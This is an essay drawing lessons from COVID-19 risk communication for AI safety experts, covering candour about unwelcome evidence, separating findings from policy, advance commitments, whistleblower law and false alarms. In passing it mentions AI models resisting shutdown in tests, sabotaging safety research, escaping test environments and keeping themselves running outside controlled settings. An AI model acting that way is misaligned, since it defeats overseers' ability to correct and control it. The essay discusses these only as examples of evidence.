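Early in the vaccination campaign, health authorities had to decide how much to say about side effects. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments in which a team led by Michael Bang Petersen (2021) tested the options with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Participants read about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some read vague reassurances, such as that it was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects. Others read specific comparisons with a flu vaccine, which made the COVID-19 vaccine look either better or worse.

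Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance was hardly any better than openness at persuading people to accept the vaccine, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. People seem to notice when a message avoids specifics, and they guess that the writer has something to hide.

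A British trial from April 2021 also found that candour did not reduce trust. In the trial, 2,928 adults read different messages about COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Communication Initiative, a network that summarises research on communication. One message was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website, while balanced messages set out risks as well as benefits and described the quality of the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced messages about as trustworthy as the persuasive ones, and that those who began with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found the balanced ones slightly more trustworthy. The result for this group matters because people who already support a warning don't need much convincing.

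The researchers repeated the comparison with messages about nuclear power, and readers trusted the balanced version more overall. Nuclear power is in some ways a closer match for AI than a vaccine is, since most people never decide whether to use it and can only support or oppose it as a policy.

Which evidence is unwelcome depends on who is speaking. For an AI company, it is usually evidence that its models are dangerous or its safety measures don't work. For a group campaigning for stricter rules, it is evidence that the danger is smaller than the group has suggested, or that the rules would do harm.

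Sandman gives an example of the second kind. In the early 1980s the American Cancer Society ran programmes to help employees stop smoking, and it commissioned an economist to show companies how much smokers cost them. The economist found that smokers saved their employers money, because they died sooner after retiring and drew less in pensions and healthcare. The society suppressed the study and went on telling companies that the programmes would save them money. Sandman argued that the society should at least drop the false claim, but he lost the argument.

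An AI safety group could end up in a similar position without having done anything wrong. Suppose it pays for a hundred tests of whether models resist being shut down, and they resist in three. If the group issues a press release about those three, it could mislead people even if every word is accurate, unless it also mentions the other 97 and explains how contrived the researchers had to make the situation. The group would also have to report its failed predictions and who funds it, and admit that slower development might delay useful drugs. The UK AI Security Institute gave this kind of context when it reported that the models that broke into its hardest network had been running without safeguards and that the network was undefended.

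A campaigner might object that openness about the vaccine did reduce acceptance, and that acceptance is what matters if the danger is real. Opponents of AI regulation are well organised and would quote every concession. A group that admits an awkward fact may also lose the vote it wants to win, while the trust it earns goes partly to the entire field, so each group has a reason to leave candour to others. Someone who expects humanity to last only five more years may also care little about the field's long-term reputation.

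Petersen's experiments weaken this objection, because vagueness hardly increased acceptance in them. A group also can't count on keeping the awkward fact secret now that journalists and rivals are looking for one. However, the experiments measured trust immediately after people had read about an imaginary vaccine, and they involved health authorities that many participants already knew. A little-known nonprofit might lose support by being candid without gaining as much trust.

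Experiments on AI messages could help to settle this if they measured trust in the people giving the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments tested messages about AI, but they measured what readers worried about. A closer equivalent of the vaccine studies would give people a confident or a qualified warning about AI, tell them that part of it had turned out to be wrong, and then ask how much they still trusted the speaker. It would also have to measure support for a policy, as Kreps and Kriner did, instead of willingness to be vaccinated. Until such evidence exists, the case for candour about AI depends on the assumption that people react to warnings about AI much as they react to warnings about vaccines.

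### Separate findings from policy

Politicians who said in 2020 that they were "following the science" were using scientists' authority to settle a question that science can't settle. *COVID-19 and the Authority of Science* (Trotter, 2021) argues that facts alone can't determine what anyone should do. People who accept the same figures can still weigh freedom against safety differently. Trotter thinks people of very different politics accept science as an authority because it is neutral on such values, and that it loses this authority when scientists present their own values as findings.

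Sandman makes the same distinction. The likely effects of closing schools are an empirical question, even if the data are poor. Whether to close them also depends on how much an infection matters compared with a lost year of school. He blames public health experts for treating both as technical questions. Francis Collins, the former head of the NIH, later admitted that people in public health attach "infinite value" to saving a life and none to the disruption this causes.

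The argument over vaccine boosters in autumn 2021 shows how scientific questions and value judgments can get mixed up. According to Sandman, experts on both sides cited the evidence, but they mainly disagreed about whether mild infections were worth preventing and whether to wait for better data on severe ones. Those were value judgments, so no study could have settled them.

Sandman suspects that experts' policy preferences often come first and shape what they believe about the facts. His most striking example is the origin of the virus. Before the pandemic, virologists disagreed about whether "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make pathogens more dangerous, were safe enough to allow. Sandman says it is hard to find anyone who opposed the experiments and thinks the virus came from an animal market, or who supported them and thinks it came from a laboratory. This close match is worrying,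 although the two questions are not quite as logically independent as he treats them, since someone who thinks laboratories are careless has a reason both to oppose risky experiments and to suspect a leak.

Outsiders can apply the same check to AI by looking for experts whose policy views aren't what one would expect from their beliefs about the danger. For years, Amodei believed that AI was dangerous but opposed a pause. Some critics who think talk of extinction is a distraction still want courts to punish AI companies for the harm they do. These cases suggest that people's beliefs about AI risk don't simply follow from the rules they want, though many people in the debate do hold the expected pairs of opinions.

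"AI could cause extinction" and "AI development should slow down" need different evidence. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a catastrophe at the current pace, *p*₁ the probability if development slows, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of slowing down, including the benefits people would have to wait for. On a simple account, slowing down is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

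A warning about extinction is a claim only about *p*₀. Two experts can agree that *p*₀ is 10% and still disagree about a slowdown. One thinks it would give researchers time to make AI safer and cut the risk to 8%. The other thinks careful companies would slow down while reckless ones caught up, raising the risk to 12%. Proving to the second expert that AI is dangerous would not change his mind, because he already believes it is.

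Computer scientists know something about whether an extra year of safety research would help, but they have no special knowledge of whether China would keep to an agreement or how a year's delay would harm patients and workers. Cowen's complaint about specialists applies here, because those questions also fall within economics and international relations.

Even within their own subject, many experts are what Sandman calls "second-hand experts", who repeat what they have heard. A few people study a question closely, and most of their colleagues know only what those few supposedly concluded. During the pandemic, many American experts believed there was a consensus for closing schools and may not have known that experts in several European countries thought schools should stay open. Sandman estimates that once about three-quarters of a field agree, the minority view tends to disappear from public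 view, because dissenters find it harder to publish or decide to keep quiet. He warns that this is an impression from his career, supported only by anecdote.

AI research must have many second-hand experts too. Most respondents to Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. If a researcher like that signs a statement about extinction, she is probably reporting her trust in Hinton or Bengio. A colleague who dismisses the danger because LeCun does is probably reporting his trust in LeCun. Neither opinion should count as much as that of someone who has examined the arguments, and both researchers would help listeners by saying how closely they have examined them.

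Some AI safety experts might answer that Trotter's conflict of values doesn't arise with extinction. A 25-year-old barman and his grandmother had different interests in a lockdown, but both would die in an extinction. On this view, if *L* is practically unlimited, *C* hardly matters, so anyone who accepts the finding ought to accept the policy.

People's values still differ on this, because a patient with a fatal disease may accept some risk to everyone for the sake of a faster cure. But if the reply is right and *C* can be ignored, the case for a slowdown depends on whether *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, since by the same reasoning a slowdown that increased the risk would be a disaster. That depends partly on how rival companies and governments would behave, and AI safety experts have less evidence about that than about the machines.

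Experts can still speak about policy. Sandman is happy for health experts to argue forcefully for health, provided that somebody with a wider view makes the decision. An AI researcher could tell a legislator what her tests found, then say that she personally favours a slowdown and which of her reasons come from outside her field. The legislator could then reject her advice without calling her a bad scientist, and still believe her test results.

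## Lessons about trust that reverse or do not apply

Some advice from the pandemic was good only because officials were giving instructions to millions of people and deaths showed within weeks whether an expert had been right about the virus. The same advice may not help AI safety experts, and in some cases they would do better to do the opposite.

### Update as the data arrive

Epidemiologists who changed their minds in 2020 could usually point to new data, and everyone knew that more data were coming. AI safety experts would learn much from outcomes only if a catastrophe happened. A few years without one barely change the estimated risk, so an expert who promises to update on outcomes is committing to almost nothing.

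She can instead name beforehand the observations that would change her mind. If a bad test result would raise her estimate of the risk, a clean one must lower it at least somewhat, or her estimates are inconsistent. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 25% chance that testers will catch the next generation of models sabotaging safety research. If that would raise her estimate to 40%, a clean result must lower it to about 13%, because her current estimate must equal the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 13.3% = 20%.

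The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed a related mistake. When a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But someone who expects to be frightened by better models already has a reason to be more worried.

Frontier AI companies have made commitments of this kind about particular abilities. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In early August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" this level in its coming Astra model and was pausing some work. On 1 September,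 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI had described the threshold before any of its models met it, outsiders have less reason to suspect that the company invented the category to advertise Astra.

But a company that sets its own threshold can also move it. Between those two announcements, OpenAI began rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had respectable reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Still, rules that change just as a model approaches the limit can't reassure anyone who hasn't compared the old text with the new. Anthropic's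 voluntary policy on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023) has changed even more often, with three new versions taking effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic at least publishes the earlier versions with the changes marked, so readers can see which promises changed.

A good commitment includes a specific outcome, a deadline and a stated level of confidence. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could match all the outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It gave a deadline of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October. The wording is a good example for other promises, but Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal concerned its work rather than how dangerous AI is.

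Anthropic is vaguer on the larger questions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could delay the model further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Nobody outside the company can tell what would satisfy him. He also writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't say what would persuade it.

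Commitments are more useful when opponents make them together. In 2025 Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in it that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do is developed and deployed within a decade. Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The two sides could argue for a long time about whether that counts as "independently" or whether mathematics is science, so a commitment has to be worded more tightly if it is to settle anything.

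Even well-worded questions may not settle much. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could keep themselves running outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, whose median estimates of the chance of catastrophe ended at 20% and 0.12%. Commitments can show outsiders whether an expert's warnings respond to evidence, but they probably can't show who is right about catastrophe.

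The original advice still applies to anything researchers can observe repeatedly, such as how often models break out of test environments. An AI safety expert who ignores new results of this kind has no better excuse than an epidemiologist who ignored the antibody surveys.

### Speak with one voice

If one health official tells people to wear masks on the bus and another tells them not to bother, passengers can't follow both. Agencies that give instructions therefore have a good reason to agree on them first. Crease (2020), in *The power of authority*, says scientific authority needs institutional consistency, along with political leadership and trust.

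AI safety experts mostly have no instructions to give. When people with no official position all use the same phrases, listeners learn mainly that they have talked to each other, and may reasonably suspect a campaign. It would help outsiders more if experts explained in their own words what they believe and where they disagree with each other.

Agreement among experts is more informative to an outsider when the experts work for rival companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic both signed. People at rival companies usually have a motive to contradict one another, so their agreement is harder to explain as loyalty to an employer.

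The signatories agreed on something fairly modest. They warned of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it down, so that the tools exist if people need them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. That is a sensible aim when each company is afraid to slow down alone, but it requires people to sign together, so the statement is poor evidence that 1,171 people each examined the danger independently.

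Rivals can also share an interest. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but it loses fewer if its rivals agree to slow down too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Amodei's call in September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had coordinated a slowdown in breach of antitrust law. The filing doesn't prove anything about the companies' motives, but it does show that unity among competitors can itself arouse suspicion.

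People from outside the industry can help with this. *We Must Act Now*, another joint warning about AI, has signatures from more than 200 researchers and economists, 15 of them Nobel laureates, as well as executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But when *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists a month earlier how AI would affect jobs, eight expected no net change, five net losses and three net growth. A short statement can attract famous signatories partly because it leaves out such disagreements.

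A single message would still be best in an emergency. If an AI system were spreading through the internet, companies would need one agency to tell them which machines to disconnect, and a debate between experts would do harm. Legislators also find it easier to act on one draft bill than on ten. In both cases somebody has to choose one action, whereas an outsider deciding what to believe can take the experts' disagreement into account.

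### Protect experts from politicians

Government scientists during the pandemic had most to fear from politicians, who could dismiss them, edit their reports or overrule them in public. The usual remedy is to make scientists more independent of the government, for example by giving them fixed terms and the right to publish.

An AI safety expert at a company depends on her employer for her salary, shares and access to the models. Lau and colleagues cite a September *New York Times* report that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. Those employees needed someone with power over OpenAI to listen to them. The government is the most obvious candidate, so distance from it would not have helped them.

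American whistleblower law currently protects public health experts in government better than AI safety experts at private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that a federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which covers a scientist at the CDC but not one at OpenAI. Private employees are generally protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers that AI safety experts worry about aren't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this lack of protection in an open letter in June 2024.

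Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI employees. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. California's SB 53 is already law, but it protects safety disclosures only when the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee must therefore estimate the size of a disaster before she can safely report the risk, and nobody knows how to do that for AI. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law covers.

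Legal protection also has limits, however well the law is written. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can hardly establish who is right. But people can support protecting such employees without believing in a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's group and the sceptics who joined them in 2025 both wanted stronger whistleblower protection.

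Experts outside AI companies need protection from funders more than from employers. Publicly funded testing helps because an evaluator on a government salary doesn't have to please donors who own shares in Anthropic. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, California's governor signed laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. These laws might make an evaluator's standing depend less on the companies that hire her.

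The old lesson still partly applies, because a government that protects experts can also punish them. In September Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax", and later that month he signed an accord on AI safety with company leaders. Experts shouldn't have to depend on the goodwill of a politician who changes position that quickly. Whistleblower laws are useful partly because a fired employee can take her case to a judge, whose job doesn't depend on the president's views on AI. Public institutes need similar safeguards, and CAISI, whose staff answer to the White House, doesn't appear to have them.

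### Heed the dissenters

The outsiders who raised the alarm early in 2020 were right about the virus while many officials were still calm, and some people concluded that they should listen to dissenters in general. For years this rule favoured AI safety experts, since most companies and governments ignored them. Now it increasingly favours their critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei heads a leading AI company, so people who think these measures unnecessary are now the dissenters.

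AI did not become safer when Amodei published his essay, so a rule that favors a different side because of the essay depends on who holds power rather than on how dangerous AI is.

Dissent alone is poor evidence that the majority of experts are wrong. Suppose a field has 2,000 experts, and each has a 1% chance of rejecting the majority view even when it is correct. About 20 will reject it, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 500 million. There will also be dissenters if the majority is wrong, so finding some is about equally likely in either case, which means a likelihood ratio of practically 1. An outsider can learn something from the dissenters' reasons, and also from their share of the field if more experts reject the majority view when it is mistaken.

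It has also become hard to say who the dissenters are. In September the US president called the warnings a hoax while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay, so either side could have claimed to be standing up to the powerful. Amodei also has critics who think he is too calm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

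Dissenters still deserve a hearing, because a majority that never answers objections can go wrong without noticing. AI safety experts face this danger as their views gain official support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that critics of the focus on extinction get plenty of attention from the media but much less from academics, and set out to state and evaluate three of their main arguments. More such work would help outsiders far more than another television debate.

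A listener can demand evidence from everyone who offers a forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks readers to imagine that its two authors predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that number seriously without seeing the evidence. The same standard applies to a number from an outsider whom the establishment has ignored and to a reassuring number from a famous sceptic.

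### Win everyone's cooperation

Public health measures needed nearly everybody to cooperate. If each infected person infects three others, the epidemic keeps growing until people cut their infectious contacts by more than two-thirds. A government can't achieve that if only a bare majority cooperates. In Nautilus' *Why people feel misinformed, confused, and terrified about the pandemic*, Sandman explained how hard it is to persuade people to keep their distance when they are too outraged to trust anything they hear. He thought the outrage drew on older grievances about freedom, equality and arrogant experts.

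Most proposed AI measures would bind only a handful of companies. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which cover the developers of the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Someone who dismissed the risk of COVID-19 could break a lockdown by holding a party, but someone who dismisses the risk of AI can't break these laws unless he runs a company they cover.

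The public's trust therefore matters mainly through elections. AI safety experts need enough voters to care about AI when they are also thinking about prices and jobs. They don't need to persuade the last tenth of the population or ask most people to change how they live. But voters may agree with a rule and never punish anyone for blocking it. Polls show wide support for slower development, yet in September Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

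An advocate of the old lesson could reply that the number of companies may not stay small. If powerful models become cheap to build, many more people will have to cooperate, including some in countries whose governments don't want to cooperate. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by Kokotajlo and five others to slow AI research, force the companies to be more open, and deliberately spread power across more companies and countries. That would make it harder for any one company to dominate, but more parties would have to keep their promises. Wide cooperation may therefore become necessary, and experts would find it hard to win quickly from people they had ignored.

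### Powers that outlast the emergency

Some people would refuse to cooperate because they expect governments to keep whatever powers they get. In an essay for the Brownstone Institute, Roger Bate argues that officials rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly after claiming them in the name of safety. He fears that the mere possibility of disaster could justify permanent control over computing, research and information. He also thinks governments learn less from mistakes than companies do, because companies face liability and competition while governments can call their failures necessary.

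The pandemic only partly supports Bate's view. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as the Act provided. In the United States, the Supreme Court ended the CDC's eviction ban, and the national emergency ended in April 2023 after Congress voted to end it. Many state legislatures cut back the powers of health officials. Bate could answer that courts and legislators forced some of these endings, but their ability to do so shows that the checks on power worked.

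A better example for him is an order that the CDC issued in March 2020, which let border officials expel migrants quickly to keep out the virus. The CDC tried to end the order a year before it finally lapsed in May 2023, but states that wanted to use it to limit migration sued to keep it. Emergency powers can last much longer. The national emergency that the United States declared after the attacks of September 2001 was still in force more than two decades later.

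In one respect, Bate's worry is more serious for AI than it was for COVID-19. People could see infections and deaths fall, and then they demanded their freedom back. No comparable figure could show that the danger from AI had passed, so officials could always say it was too early to relax. Bate would also have predicted the secrecy of the White House's testing framework.

On the other hand, a power to block a model's release restricts companies with excellent lawyers, unlike lockdowns, which applied to people who mostly had none. It also doesn't confine ordinary citizens to their homes. And competition doesn't restrain AI companies as reliably as he suggests. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think competition pushes each company to keep accelerating when it would rather slow down.

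The sensible response to Bate is to specify in the law how the powers would end. Legislators could make them expire after a few years unless they voted to renew them, and could list beforehand the test results that would justify relaxing the rules. Officials might still find excuses to renew the powers, but they would have to do so in public.

### Point to the harm prevented

When a precaution works, it removes the evidence that it was needed. If a lockdown works, few people die, and its opponents can say that the virus was never very dangerous. During the pandemic people called this the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used the phrase in 1981 to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person who takes part.

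Public health experts had a partial answer, because countries responded to the same virus in different ways. An earlier volume by Coman, Lilleker and Gregor (*Risk Communication during COVID-19 and National and Global Lessons Learned*) compared crisis communication in 27 countries during the first waves and found that approaches varied widely. People could also compare deaths. By the end of 2020 Sweden, which had imposed relatively few restrictions, had roughly ten times the reported death rate of neighbouring Norway. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap the restrictions explain, but they can at least compare the two countries.

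A global AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so if governments slow AI down and nothing terrible follows, there will be no world without a slowdown to compare with. Supporters will say the slowdown worked, opponents will say there was never any danger, and the absence of a catastrophe will be consistent with both claims.

The Millennium Bug shows how hard it can be to tell a false alarm from a disaster that was prevented. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Pitcher (2026), who worked on the problem in Britain's Cabinet Office, lists it in *AI alarmism is all too human* among the apocalyptic warnings that came to nothing, but he also writes that nothing happened "because we were on top of it". If that is true, the warning was correct and should not be on the list. Countries that had prepared much less,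 such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But this comparison is possible only because countries prepared to different degrees.

AI safety experts can still point to smaller harms they have prevented. They can run the same model with and without a safeguard in a closed test environment and count how often each version does something dangerous. The version without the safeguard serves as a comparison, as Sweden did for countries with stricter COVID-19 restrictions. These tests can show that a particular safeguard works, but not that it prevented a global catastrophe.

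### The cost of repeated alarms

Because nobody can prove that a catastrophe was averted, warnings about AI may come to look like a series of false alarms. Even a sensible warning policy produces some false alarms. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* treats a warning system as a rule that combines a forecast with the losses from each possible result. In the simplest version, taking precautions costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. A warning is worthwhile if *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/*L*.

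If a disaster would do ten times as much harm as the precautions against it, forecasters should warn people whenever its probability is above 10%. About nine in ten of the warnings they issue at just over 10% will be false alarms, even though the forecasters have made no mistake. Worse disasters justify warnings at lower probabilities, so a good forecaster will seem to have been wrong about them more often.

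Engineers set alarm thresholds low for the same reason, which leads to more false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research on what psychologists call the cry-wolf phenomenon, in which operators who had heard many false alarms trusted the system less, reacted more slowly and responded less often.

Experiments give mixed support to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether the sounds were fairly reliable or not. In some earlier driving studies, more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, while in others the rate hardly mattered. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore a faulty system suffered less when it missed a real hazard. All of these studies concern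 people who hear a sound repeatedly while driving, so they offer only weak guidance about someone who reads a warning about extinction every few months.

Volcano warnings are a closer match, since they are rare and both false alarms and missed eruptions do great harm. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière, and the feared eruption never came. Yet *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, which wrongly places the volcano on Saint Vincent, notes that people later judged the evacuation justified. By contrast, the failure to evacuate people from around Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where an eruption killed about 23,000 in 1985, brought lasting criticism. These cases may offer less reassurance to AI safety experts who would rather warn too often than too seldom, because the people of Guadeloupe had felt the earthquakes and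 seen the ash, and so could tell that the officials hadn't imagined the danger, while most people have no such experience of AI.

During the pandemic, researchers could also measure how often a warning system raised false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* compared ways of predicting COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties. The crudest method raised 617 false alarms, about 1.7 for every real outbreak, while one that combined several sources of data raised 110, or about 0.3 per outbreak. Officials could use these rates to choose the better system, but nobody can calculate such a rate for warnings of an AI catastrophe.

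Careful wording can reduce the damage. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests that people stop complying mainly when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing, and that officials should present it as a sign of raised risk. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* gives similar advice about COVID-19 tests. If health officials admit that some of the people they ask to isolate may not be infected, it will be easier to ask the same people again later. If an AI safety expert says there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and none occurs, the outcome neither refutes nor confirms her estimate.

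Listeners don't always keep track of who raised which alarm. In his column for The Patriot Post, Bauer discounts Coxon's warning partly because "radical leftists" have predicted the end of humanity for decades. Those predictions came from different people and concerned different dangers, so their failure is weak evidence about AI. But many readers will reason as Bauer does, and AI safety experts will give them more examples if they attach dates to their fears. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, many people will wrongly remember that he predicted one.
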